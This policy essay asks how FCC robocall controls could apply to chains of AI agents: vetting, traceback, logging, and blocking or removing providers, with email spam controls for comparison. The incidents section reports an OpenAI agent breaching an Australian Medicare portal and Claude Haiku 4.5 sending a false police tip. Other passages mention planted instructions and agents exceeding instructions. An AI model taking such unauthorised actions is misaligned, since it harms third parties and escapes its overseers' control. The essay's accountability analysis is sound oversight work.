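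Industry groups have worried more about cost and rigidity. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reports that comments on the customer proposals urged caution. One alternative is to publish guidance and protect any carrier that follows it from punishment. The FCC links this idea to filings by two trade groups, INCOMPAS and the Voice on the Net Coalition. The National Consumer Law Center opposes this kind of safe harbour because carriers would have a reason to complete the checklist and do nothing more. This concern is serious because SK Teleco had both a filing in the database and a signing credential.

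The FCC expected the costs of checking neighbours to be modest. It believed that responsible carriers already did most of what it proposed, and that an upstream company could send the same documents to every carrier it dealt with. The FCC was asking for evidence on these assumptions. A small carrier with no compliance staff may find them optimistic, though it could hire an outside firm to do the checks. The FCC also considered letting carriers skip some checks on any neighbour with a signing credential, if the STI-GA first vetted applicants properly. It hesitated because a carrier that had never collected a neighbour's details would have nothing to compare with later evidence.

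### Which agent companies would register

The companies that run agents should register. In the debt case, those are A, B and C. A's customer would not register, just as telephone subscribers do not. A company that only develops a language model would not register either, because it does not know the customers or see the tasks. A company that puts its own brand on an agent that someone else operates should register, as telephone resellers must, because it is often the only company that knows the customer.

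A useful filing would name the company's owners and its real place of business, and state what its agents do and whether they pass tasks to other companies. It would explain how the company checks its customers and give a contact who must answer questions about abuse within a day. It should list the public keys used to verify the company's signatures on agent cards and tasks, so C can tell which business is behind a signed request.

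Requiring registration for every handoff would be excessive. Like level A attestation, registration could apply only to risky tasks, which should also include changing someone else's records. For those tasks, a company would accept handoffs only from registered companies and from customers it has identified itself. Exempting small companies altogether would be risky, because a dishonest operator could split its business among several of them.

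Checks on customers could follow the same division. A can let people search public information without asking who they are, and ask for proof of identity before its agent hires a collector. Limiting identity checks matters more for agents than for telephones, because people tell agents about their health, debts and relationships. Attaching a passport number to every such conversation would create an attractive target for thieves. A has an advantage over a telephone company because it can compare a customer's stated purpose for the account with what the customer asks the agent to do.

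Checking identity would let A know whom to pursue afterwards and would deter some people from inventing debts, but it would not show that the debt was real.

### Checks before accepting a handoff

The FCC's five categories carry over quite well to agent chains, with the important change that each company would check the neighbours it sends tasks to as well as those it receives tasks from. Telephone carriers look mainly upstream, because harmful calls come from there. In an agent chain, A also needs to look downstream, since B can pick the wrong man or send back a false result.

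| Category | What an agent company would do | Example from the debt case |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Ask who owns the neighbour, what its agents do and whether they pass tasks on | A learns that B uses outside firms to contact people |
| Compliance | Look up the neighbour's registration, keys and enforcement record | C finds that B's registration has lapsed |
| Verification | Speak to a person at the company and give its agent test tasks | A asks B's agent to find someone with a common name, to see if it asks for a date of birth |
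| Monitoring | Compare the tasks with the business that the neighbour described | C notices that a people-finding service has started to request debt collection |
| Action | Limit or stop handoffs until the neighbour explains | C refuses B's requests to contact strangers but still accepts other work |

Test tasks are the most valuable addition. A can send B's agent a hundred invented requests and measure how often it makes a mistake or goes beyond its instructions, whereas a telephone company can learn little about a neighbour's honesty by placing a call through it. The results can go out of date overnight if B changes its model or an attacker changes the text that the agent reads. B should therefore have to tell A about important changes before they take effect, and A should repeat some tests at random. Telephone companies have ten business days to update their database filings, which would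 be much too slow for agents.

Monitoring could be more effective than in telephony, because C's agent reads every request. Reading them also creates a privacy problem that carriers mostly avoid. C should keep only what it needs to spot a pattern, such as the type of action and the company that requested it, and look at the full text only when something seems wrong.

Speed is another obstacle. A person at one carrier can talk to the owner of another before the two sign a contract, but B's agent may discover C and send it a task within seconds. The slow checks would have to happen earlier. An approved vetting firm could check C once a year, and B's system could look up the result at the handoff. The FCC expects similar firms to become clearing houses that notice patterns across many carriers, but would leave each carrier responsible for the outcome. Agent rules should likewise leave each company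 responsible for the outcome, because otherwise companies would have a reason to choose the vetting firm that approved partners most easily.

A per-call fine would also need adapting. One task from A could lead to a single text message or to ten thousand, so a fine per task would be the same for very different amounts of harm. A fine per person affected would be closer to the purpose of the FCC's proposal.

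### Why it costs less to check neighbours than users

The United States had 471 million telephone connections in June 2024, according to figures the FCC cites, or about 43,000 for every company in the database. The FCC gives this ratio as a reason to vet neighbouring providers more strictly than ordinary customers. Each carrier deals directly with only a small share of the other companies, and a business whose calls depend on passing the checks is more likely to answer questions than a household.

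Checking neighbours could reduce the work just as much for agents. Suppose C takes tasks from 30 companies, each with 100,000 customers. If C checks its neighbours, it needs records on 30 companies, rather than on up to three million people it has never dealt with. Each of those companies identifies its own customers, which is easier because it already has their accounts and usually their payment details. Keeping fewer copies of people's identity documents also leaves fewer places to steal them from.

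But this saves money only if somebody checks the customers, and C needs a way to find out whether A does. When the Cloud Communications Alliance suggested that telephone companies could rely on customer checks made by others, the FCC declined for now, partly because this could create a loophole. In an agent chain, C has to rely partly on A. C could reduce the risk by occasionally choosing a task at random and asking, through B, for proof that A had checked the customer behind it. A could give the proof to an auditor without telling C the customer's name.

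The number of neighbours could also grow. Companies today usually set up their agent connections one partner at a time, which keeps the number manageable. If agents start choosing new partners for each task, C might have thousands of neighbours in a month, most of which it would never deal with again. Shared vetting would then matter much more, and C would have less history to compare with each company's current behaviour.

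SK Teleco's neighbours had few companies to check and plenty of evidence, but they still did not act. C may have more reason to be careful, because it is likely to be liable for messages its own agent writes, whereas a carrier is usually protected from liability for what callers say. That should make C more selective about B if C has assets to lose.

### Agents that people run themselves

A telephone fraudster who owns all the equipment needed to place a million calls still needs a carrier to deliver them. But anyone can download an open-source agent and a language model, run them on a home computer or a rented server, and connect to the internet. Nobody has to approve the software, and the internet provider sees only encrypted traffic. The user is in effect their own originating provider, and no separate company has checked who they are.

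A register cannot prevent this; it can only affect what happens when the agent asks a registered company for something. The gateway provider is a good model, because it is the domestic company that takes responsibility for traffic from a source the regulator cannot control. Under an equivalent rule for agents, the first registered company to accept a task from an unregistered agent would take on the originating provider's duties. If the creditor in the debt case ran his own agent and went directly to B, B would have to identify him before searching for anyone, as A would have. B could also refuse the task. People could still run their own agents, but they could not use an unregistered one to hide from the companies that act for them.

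The rule would need a cheap way for honest individuals and small firms to identify themselves, or it would push them towards the biggest agent companies. A person could verify their identity once with a vetting firm and attach the proof to their agent's requests. This would also suit researchers who need to run their own software.

Vetting is weakest against an agent that does not need another company's agent. The creditor's agent could find the man through an ordinary search engine and threaten him through an email account. No agent company could check the request because there would be no handoff. The remaining controls belong to the services the agent uses, such as the email company, the telephone carrier that delivers its texts, and the bank that receives the $400. Some of these already have to identify their customers. If agent companies become much stricter than these services, abusers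 have an obvious reason to bypass the agent companies.

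## Tracing an abuse back to its source

When vetting fails and C's agent threatens the wrong man, someone has to find out who started the task. The FCC (2025) told Congress that US investigators once needed a separate subpoena for every carrier on a call's path. They now rely heavily on the Industry Traceback Group, led by the trade association USTelecom, which asks each carrier in turn where the call came from. The group began as a voluntary effort, and its director, Bercu (2025), credits the TRACED Act with giving it formal status. Carriers now have to answer its requests.

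### How the group traces a call

Carriers must also answer traceback requests from the FCC and from civil and criminal law enforcement. Staff at the Industry Traceback Group decide which traces the group opens. Its *Policies and Procedures* (2022) requires a credible source, and staff must judge that the calls are fraudulent, abusive or unlawful and that the case is worth the effort. Cases come from member carriers, enforcement agencies and call-analytics companies such as YouMail, which passes on voicemails that its users have flagged. Organisations whose name or customers the callers are abusing can also refer cases, but may have to pay a fee. A person who gets a scam call can complain but cannot demand a trace.

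Staff enter the details of one call on a secure website, which notifies the terminating provider. That company looks up the call in its records and enters the name of the provider that handed it over. The website then notifies that provider, which does the same. The trace moves upstream until it reaches a dead end or the originating provider, which should know the customer. One traced call usually represents a campaign of near-identical calls, often hundreds of thousands or millions.

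Some scammers ask the victim to call back at a given number. The group can then skip tracing the original call and ask the company that serves the callback number who its customer is. In the debt case, the equivalent would be to start with the account that received the $400.

If a carrier does not reply, the group closes the trace, records where it stopped and can report the carrier to the authorities. In November 2026 the FCC cut off eight companies that had failed to answer several requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

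### Four days for four carriers

US federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, require each carrier to respond in full to a trace request within 24 hours. If a trace passes through four carriers one after another and each takes the full 24 hours, a trace that starts at 9 a.m. on Monday takes four days and ends at 9 a.m. on Friday.

A trace can take longer because the clock stops on weekends and public holidays. One that starts at 3 p.m. on a Wednesday could last six days, until 3 p.m. the following Tuesday. Time zones can add to the delay, because a request that reaches an office after 5:30 p.m. local time counts as arriving at 8 a.m. on the next business day.

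The FCC explained the deadline in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal. Carriers keep their call records for different lengths of time, so a slow trace may reach a carrier after it has deleted the relevant record. One slow carrier also holds up the whole trace. INCOMPAS asked for 48 hours, or for permission to acknowledge a request and answer later, but the FCC thought dishonest carriers would use the acknowledgement to stall. The FCC set the same deadline for domestic and foreign calls because a carrier in the middle of the path may not know where a call began. It believes that many, perhaps most, carriers already answer in less than 24 hours.

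### Results of the traces

The latest full set of annual figures is for 2024. The FCC (2026) asked for the 2025 data by 1 May 2026, but it usually publishes its yearly report in late December, a delay that the trade news site Commsrisk has criticised. The figures below come from a letter the Industry Traceback Group (2025) sent to the FCC.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
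| Traces of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average steps per trace | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Carriers identified | 699 | 714 |
| Carriers that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed traces in which the originating provider warned the caller or cut it off | 84% | 69% |

The letter does not give the share of traces that reached the originating provider or the average time they took, which would be the best measures of how well the system works. A five-step trace, close to the 2024 average, would take a week including the weekend if every carrier used its full 24 hours. The 69% is also less impressive than it looks, because it includes callers who got only a warning.

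Of the 714 carriers in the 2024 traces, 275 were new to the group. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the group kept finding 30 or more new carriers a month. A trace may therefore end at a company with no history. The same summary reports that fewer than 10% of traces ended abroad in 2025, compared with about half in 2020. But carriers state their own country, so part of the drop may come from foreign operators that registered American addresses.

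Dishonest carriers have adapted to tracing. Some pose as other companies, using web addresses that look like the real ones, so that a trace leads to the wrong business. More of them now reply that they cannot find the call. The group responds by holding responsible the neighbour that named the impostor or uncooperative carrier. This is sensible because the neighbour chose to do business with the company and should know who it is. In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, a carrier said that someone had hacked its customer's account or system, which would mean the trace had reached another victim.

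### Agent logs that stop at the company's border

A telephone call can be traced because neighbouring carriers each record it with the same two numbers and nearly the same time. Agent companies' logs may be much more detailed but impossible to match, because each company uses its own wording and its own identifier for the task. If B's agent handled 10,000 tasks that morning, C cannot tell which one led to its own task, and B can tell only if its software recorded the connection.

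Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. Each organisation can log and oversee its own agents, but nobody can join the logs across the boundary between organisations. They propose three remedies that work together:

- **A shared identity system.** Any company can check which person or organisation is behind an agent. Without this, a trace can end at an agent that belongs to none of the participants.
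- **A shared log that shows tampering.** Companies can verify that nobody has altered an entry since it was made.
- **Signed segments.** Each company signs the record of what its own agents did on its own systems.

One common way to reveal tampering is to give each log entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it. If B changes an old entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. B could recalculate them all, so it should also send its latest fingerprint to an outside body every few minutes.

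Signing a segment commits the company to one version of events, although, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that the record is true. Signing also helps when carriers reply, as they increasingly do, that they cannot find the call. If C holds a request signed with B's key, B cannot plausibly deny sending it unless it claims that someone stole the key.

If B's agent found C through a public card, C may not belong to any such system, and the trace would depend on C's willingness to cooperate. Reid and colleagues also note that no one is clearly responsible for making different vendors' identity systems work together.

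Tracing agents one company at a time would be too slow even with good records. Under the telephone deadline, C, B and A could take three working days between them to respond. An agent sending one threat a minute, day and night, would send 4,320 in three days, and more if a weekend intervened. But if every record carried an identifier for the whole chain, and A's signed statement travelled with the task, an investigator could contact all three companies at once. Their systems could name the neighbouring company within seconds, and staff could have up to a day to review and release the full record. Unlike the acknowledgement that the FCC rejected, this quick answer would contain what the investigator needs to continue.

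### What a handoff record needs to contain

Unlike a call record, B's record has to show how the task changed while B had it.

| Field | Does a call record hold it? | What it would show in the debt case |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier for the whole chain | No, but the numbers and time usually suffice | Which records at A, B and C belong together |
| Times of receipt and handoff | Yes | The order of events |
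| Neighbour on each side | Yes | That B took the task from A and gave part of it to C |
| Signed statement about the customer | Only where carriers sign calls | Which company can identify the customer |
| Instruction as received | No | That A asked B only to find the debtor |
| Instruction as passed on | No | That B asked C to contact him |
| Other text the agent used | No | The credit file that B's agent matched, or instructions that an attacker planted |
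| Permission, and when the agent last checked it | No | Whether anyone had approved contact |
| Actions, with their exact inputs | No | The messages that C's agent sent and the number it used |
| Result sent back | No | What C told B, and what B then told A |
| Model and software version | No | Whether other tasks may have the same fault |

The most important additions are the instruction as received and the instruction as passed on. Suppose the customer gave A's agent a date of birth. If A's outgoing request lacks it, A's agent left it out. If A's outgoing request and B's incoming one both include it but B's agent still chose a man with a different date, the mistake was B's. If the two companies' copies of a request differ, either something went wrong in transmission or one company has changed its record. Investigators need exact copies because an agent's summary could leave out the same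 detail again.

Reid and colleagues give a good example of why it matters to record when an agent checked its permission. A buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer servers, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it during several days of negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it commits the buyer to spending more than the new limit. A record of the purchase alone would not show whether the buyer set the wrong limit or the agent used an old one.

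Records also have to support searches in the other direction. Once an investigator finds that B's agent ignores dates of birth, they need to find everyone else it matched wrongly, including people contacted through companies other than C.

Even perfect records would not explain the forty collectors, because tracing any one chain would reveal nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend shared monitoring and incident reports for patterns that no single company can see.

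### Privacy and trade secrets

Call records are sensitive because they show who spoke to whom. Handoff records would be much more sensitive because they would contain what people tell their agents. Storing them centrally would be a serious risk even if the operator were honest.

Each company could keep its own full records and put only their fingerprints in the shared log. During a trace, B would hand over the text of one task, and the investigator would recalculate the fingerprint to check that B had not edited it. The calculation should include a random number, since otherwise an outsider could guess a short instruction and test the guess against the log. B could also delete personal data when the law required it, and the fingerprint left in the log would reveal almost nothing.

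Reid and colleagues suggest another precaution for data that crosses company borders. The agent works with placeholders such as "customer ID", and separate software inserts the real values when it sends the message. Records could also keep the placeholders, although free text would still reveal a good deal.

Companies may object that traces would reveal their suppliers, customers and methods. Telephone carriers have similar worries, and the Industry Traceback Group limits what each of them learns. A downstream carrier typically learns only where the investigation ended. Carriers may use what they learn in a trace only to investigate and stop suspicious calls. Law enforcement needs a subpoena or similar order for detailed records, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The group received 330 such demands in 2024, up from 198 the year before. Its *For Providers* quotes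 the FCC's view that contract terms that delay or prevent cooperation are contrary to the spirit of the TRACED Act.

These limits would suit agents reasonably well. Most of B's secrets are in its model, standing instructions and software, and an investigator rarely needs those to see what B received and sent. The text that B's agent consulted is harder to share, because it could reveal where B gets its data. B could show that text to an independent examiner, who would report only whether it contained planted instructions or a false match.

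US rules require the group that traces telephone abuse to be a neutral third party, yet its executive committee consists of carriers that fund it at specified levels. No other organisation applied for the role in 2024. If a group tracing abuse among AI agents had the same structure, the largest companies might learn who their smaller rivals' customers and suppliers were. Agent rules should therefore keep the companies' staff away from individual cases.

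### Two incidents that needed no chain

Two incidents in 2026 show that tracing can be slow even when only one company is involved. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

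In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, and it considered the impact minimal. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police said it was unacceptable that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

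Neither case involved a handoff, and each developer was dealing with its own agent. The problem was that the affected organisation did not know there was anything to trace. Telephone tracing starts when someone notices a suspicious call, but a police officer who sees one odd tip among many has little reason to suspect an AI company's test, and no standard way to ask. If the agent had signed its web request and included a contact address for reporting problems, the police could have sent Anthropic a query the day the tip arrived.

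A company that finds such an incident itself also needs someone to tell. Many websites publish a contact for security problems, but small businesses and private individuals usually do not. In a chain, A might discover that its customer had lied but not know whom C had contacted. A would need a way to send a warning downstream through B, using the same identifier that investigators use to trace upstream.

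The delays also affect how long companies need to keep records. The Traceback Group keeps its investigation data for at least two years, while carriers decide how long to keep ordinary call records. An agent company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had nothing left to examine by the time a problem like the Philadelphia tip came to light.

### Reporting deadlines in New York and California

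New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both deadlines are far shorter than the delays in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases.

Yet the deadlines might not have helped. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so it does not limit how long an agent's action can go unnoticed. The report goes to a state emergency office, which does not have to tell a foreign government or a city police department. SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or the theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. On the published facts,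 neither the breach nor the false tip seems to qualify. The threats in the debt case would not qualify either. If A, B and C rented their models from someone else, they would probably have no duty to report under either law.

The short deadline is still worth copying, combined with a duty to tell the people affected. The General Data Protection Regulation already does this for personal data. A company normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, and must tell the people concerned without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. An equivalent rule for agents would also have to cover harm without a data breach, such as a false police tip or a threat to the wrong man. C should tell him, since it has his number, but A and B would have to pass on what they knew within hours, before C's agent contacted him again.

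## Refusing, blocking and disconnecting a provider

A trace does little good unless other companies can refuse to deal with the company it identifies. For most of their history, American telephone companies could not easily do this, because the law obliged them to connect with each other and to complete calls. The FCC therefore had to permit blocking before it could require it. Email developed under the opposite rule, that the owner of a mail server can refuse any message.

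### The duty to connect

In the early twentieth century, AT&T refused to connect many independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, and some towns had two telephone systems whose customers could not call each other. The Communications Act of 1934 let the FCC order carriers to connect their networks. It also required carriers to provide service on reasonable request and forbade unreasonable discrimination.

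The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local telephone service to competition, went further. Section 251 requires every telecommunications carrier to interconnect with the others, directly or through a third network. Established local companies must also negotiate in good faith, let a competitor connect at any technically feasible point, and give it a connection as good as their own on reasonable terms. If the two sides cannot agree, Section 252 gives either of them from the 135th to the 160th day after the request for interconnection to ask the state regulator to arbitrate. The regulator must decide within nine months of the request. Congress imposed these duties because a company that serves nearly everyone in a town could keep a newcomer out of business, at little loss to itself, by refusing to carry calls between their customers.

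Carriers also had to complete calls they would rather have dropped. By 2007, some long-distance companies were blocking calls to free conference lines in rural areas, where local carriers charged high fees to deliver them. FCC staff ruled that the companies could not do this, partly because blocking would make the whole network less reliable. The dispute was over fees, not fraud, but the ruling left carriers unsure whether they could legally block suspected robocalls.

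### From permitted to compulsory blocking

The FCC removed that doubt in stages. The dates below are those of its decisions, except for September 2021, when the duty took effect.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | Carriers may block calls for customers who ask them to |
| November 2017 | Carriers may block calls from numbers that cannot be genuine, such as unassigned ones, without asking the customer |
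| June 2019 | Carriers may block calls that their software identifies as unwanted, unless the customer opts out |
| July 2020 | Carriers that block in good faith get protection from liability |
| September 2021 | Carriers must refuse calls that come directly from an originating provider with no entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database |
| May 2022 | Gateway providers must block illegal calls when the FCC notifies them |
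| May 2023 | Similar duties apply to other domestic carriers |
| February 2025 | Every carrier on a call's path must block numbers that their holders never use to place calls |

The 2020 protection applies to two kinds of blocking. A carrier is not liable for mistakenly blocking a legitimate call if it used reasonable analytics that took caller authentication into account, treated all callers and competitors alike, and let its customers opt out. It is also not liable for blocking all calls from an upstream provider that has failed to act on an FCC warning. The protection covers only liability under the Communications Act and the FCC's own rules, so a caller could still sue for breach of contract.

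The FCC forbids carriers from blocking a call to 911, the American emergency number, unless they know without a doubt that it is unlawful. Carriers must also make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency call centres. A business whose calls a carrier blocks by mistake can complain free of charge, and the carrier has to report on progress within 24 hours.

### Removal from the database

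Carriers may accept calls only from companies listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database, so the FCC can cut a company off by deleting its entry, without touching the company's equipment or going to court. The FCC acknowledges that this depends on other carriers blocking the company's calls.

On 13 November 2026, the FCC removed eight companies, including Quantum Link VOIP and Summit Industries, from its Robocall Mitigation Database because they had ignored several traceback requests. Other carriers then had two days to block all traffic from the eight, according to *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026). Since February 2024, every company in the database has had to promise the FCC that it will answer such requests. The FCC could therefore remove the eight for breaking that promise, without first proving that they had carried illegal calls.

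Keith reports that more than 1,400 companies have lost their entries since January 2025. Nearly all of those removals happened in August 2025. In December 2024 the FCC had ordered 2,411 companies to correct faulty filings or explain why they should stay in the database. It removed 185 of them on 6 August and over 1,200 more later that month. Each of the 185 had turned up in at least one trace, as the originating provider, the gateway provider or a company that did not respond. The larger group lost their entries over paperwork. According to the order quoted in the Cloud Communications Alliance's *DO NOT ACCEPT TRAFFIC LIST*, they had no plan against robocalls or one that lacked information due in February 2024. Some of these companies may have been helping scammers, but others had probably closed or neglected a form, so the total is a poor guide to how many robocallers lost service.

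Smaller removals have continued. TCPAWorld's *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers* (2026) describes 14 companies that took no meaningful steps to comply after the FCC ordered them to correct their filings and show why it should not remove them. In October, the FCC told carriers to block Digital Solutions, which had neither dealt with suspected illegal calls nor corrected its filing, according to Keith's *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* (2026). Warning companies first protects those that made an honest mistake, but it also gives dishonest ones time to prepare a replacement.

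### Coming back under a new name

A removed company may file again only with the express approval of two FCC bureaus, but its owners can set up another company with a clean record. SK Teleco, the company behind many of the fake Walmart calls, apparently did this through Mexico IP Phone more than a year before losing its own entry. *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that the FCC banned Mexico IP Phone in October 2026 for using deceptive and illegal methods. That was about 18 months after Mexico IP Phone took over the calls.

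It is unclear how often removed companies return, since one that succeeds looks like an unrelated newcomer. In July 2026, the FCC asked how it could keep them out. It is also concerned that companies delete their own filings to escape enforcement, because a deleted filing disappears from public view. The FCC could forbid deletion while a company faces possible removal, or let companies suspend a filing but not delete it.

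The FCC also proposed to keep contact and other identifying details of companies' owners and managers out of the public database. This is reasonable for privacy, but a neighbouring carrier would need those details to recognise a returning owner, so the FCC would have to do more of that matching itself. Some companies already upload documents that the FCC's software cannot read, and the FCC suspects that some of them do so on purpose.

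### How email receivers decide

Anyone can set up a mail server and send messages to any other server without signing a contract or joining a register. The receiver decides what to accept. In the US, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 leaves mail companies free to refuse messages, and Section 230 protects services that in good faith block material they consider objectionable.

Receivers first need to know whether a message comes from the domain it displays, such as a bank's. Three standards help them check. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiver checks whether the connecting server is on it. SPF often fails when somebody forwards a message, because the forwarding server is not on the list. It also checks a return address that the reader never sees, rather than the displayed one.

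DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a signature to the message, which the receiver checks with a public key that the bank publishes. The signature stays valid when the message is forwarded, as long as nobody changes the signed text. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain in the sender's address that the reader sees to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The bank also publishes a request to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail, but the receiver can ignore it.

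A spammer can buy a domain and pass all three checks, so receivers also consider the sender's reputation. Many use blocklists, which are shared lists of internet addresses that send spam. Spamhaus, a non-profit founded in 1998, runs some of the best known. A mail server can look up the sender's address while a message is arriving and refuse the message within a fraction of a second. Each receiver chooses which blocklists to trust, and operators cannot make anyone use theirs.

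In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began enforcing stricter rules for bulk senders. Google applies them to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must use all three standards, let recipients unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%, or 15 per 5,000 messages. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer mail services in May 2025.

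Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. This figure measures authentication, not spam, some of which comes from properly authenticated domains. Still, email authentication spread much faster than call signing, partly because its standards were already about a decade old and did not require anyone to replace a telephone exchange. The penalty also mattered, because a shop that ignored the rules risked losing contact with its Gmail customers within weeks.

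### The disconnection of McColo

Receivers can refuse spam only after somebody has sent it, but carriers can disconnect its source. In November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California. McColo housed servers that controlled several of the largest botnets, networks of infected home computers that send spam without their owners' knowledge. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the *Washington Post*, showed evidence of this to the carriers that connected McColo to the internet. Hurricane Electric said that it ended its connections within an hour of looking into it. Global Crossing also disconnected McColo, and no court or regulator had ordered either carrier to do so.

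Estimates of the fall in worldwide spam ranged from half to three-quarters, with Google's at about 70%. Four days after the disconnection, McColo briefly got back online through another carrier's network, and the operators of one botnet used those hours to move control of it to servers in Russia. Google found that spam had returned to its previous level by late March 2009, about four months after the disconnection.

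Four months with much less spam is a good result for a few hours' work by two companies. But the infected computers were still there, and their operators only needed to find another host. The disconnection might have lasted longer if other carriers had agreed in advance not to take McColo on.

### Public removal and private refusal

An email provider can block a sender in seconds, without giving notice first. The FCC took almost 17 months to remove SK Teleco and more than eight months to remove the companies with faulty filings. Most of that time went to notices and chances to reply, since the blocking itself takes only two days.

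Private refusals are probably mistaken more often than removals by the FCC, though nobody counts the two kinds of mistake in the same way. Blocklist operators sometimes list a whole range of addresses to put pressure on a hosting company, which also blocks that company's honest customers. In 2006 Verizon settled a class action from customers who had lost legitimate messages when its spam filters blocked mail from abroad. A wrongful removal by the FCC does more harm, because every honest customer of the carrier loses the ability to call most people.

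The telephone system handles appeals better than email does. A company that the FCC removes knows why and can challenge the decision. A sender blocked by a mail company may get only an error code and a web form, and courts offer little help. When Spamhaus listed the marketing company e360 Insight as a spammer, e360 sued. It won $11.7 million in 2006 after Spamhaus stopped defending the case, but appeals had reduced the award to $3 by 2011. In 2022, the Republican National Committee alleged that Gmail was sending its fundraising messages to spam folders for political reasons. A federal court dismissed the complaint in 2023, partly because of Section 230.

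Email also gives large providers a lot of power. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft set rules for bulk mail without public consultation, and nearly every business has to follow them. The rules are sensible, but a small company that disagrees with them has no regulator to turn to.

These differences suggest using the two approaches for different decisions. An individual receiver should be able to refuse quickly and for almost any reason, because a sender it wrongly refuses can still reach everyone else. Shutting a company out of the whole network does far more damage, so it needs a public decision, stated reasons and a chance to appeal. A private company that controls access to a large part of the network falls between these two cases.

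### Refusing an agent's task

Agent companies can currently refuse requests from other companies, as a mail receiver can refuse mail. The A2A protocol lets C's agent reject a task, and no general rule obliges C to work for B.

C should start with the narrowest block that would stop the harm. If A's customer is lying, C could refuse only that customer's tasks, using the random identifier in A's signed statement. This works only if A uses the same identifier for the customer each time, which would also let C build a profile of that person. A could limit this by changing identifiers every few months, except for customers who have been reported. If the problem is that B's agent ignores dates of birth, C could refuse B's requests to contact people and still accept other work. Refusing everything makes sense when B is dishonest or does not answer traces.

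A refused agent may try another provider, much as telephone routing software sends a rejected call through another carrier. But B's agent can also reword the request until another company's agent accepts it. C could therefore return a signed refusal with a short reason, such as "no approval to contact this person", and the rules could require B to attach it to any later attempt at the same task. A dishonest B would leave it out, but a trace would then reveal the omission. The reason should not explain how C detected the problem, because that could help bad actors avoid detection. The FCC has the same worry about making carriers describe their call analytics in detail.

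A company could be excluded from the whole network much faster than a telephone provider can. If companies check the register at every risky handoff, they could all learn of a removal within minutes. The body that runs the register could suspend a company for a few days on strong evidence and hear its side during that time, before deciding whether to remove it.

Blocking an agent company is harder than rejecting a new phone call in one respect, because the block can interrupt a task. If C cuts B off partway through, C's agent may already have cancelled someone's old insurance policy without buying the new one. A block should therefore apply to new tasks first, and the companies should finish or undo harmless tasks already under way. Cancellations, warnings that an agent has the wrong person, trace requests and some other messages should always get through, as 911 calls do.

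A disconnected agent company can return under a new name at least as easily as a carrier can. Mail companies are wary of new senders, so an honest business with a new domain starts with a few messages a day and sends more as its reputation grows. Agent companies could partly solve the problem in the same way, by limiting a new partner to a small number of risky tasks at first. A new name would then be of little use to an abuser for several weeks. Honest newcomers would face the same delay, but they could shorten it by passing a fuller vetting.

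The nearest equivalent to disconnecting McColo is for a model developer or cloud company to cut off an abusive agent company that rents from it. The cutoff could take effect within minutes, but the abuser could switch to an openly available model on another company's servers, probably in less than the four months that spammers needed. Cutting off the agent company would also leave all its honest customers without service.

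### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The main legal fight over refusing agents is about shopping. In November 2024, Amazon objected to a feature from the AI company Perplexity that bought goods through Amazon Prime accounts managed by Perplexity. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity agreed to stop, but Amazon says Perplexity broke the agreement. In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. A browser normally sends each website a label that identifies its software. Perplexity did not use the label to show when its agent was active, which would have allowed Amazon to block the agent.

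Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law. It won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that both laws concern the person who gains access to a computer, and that this person was the user. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping the agent gain access. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates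 Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

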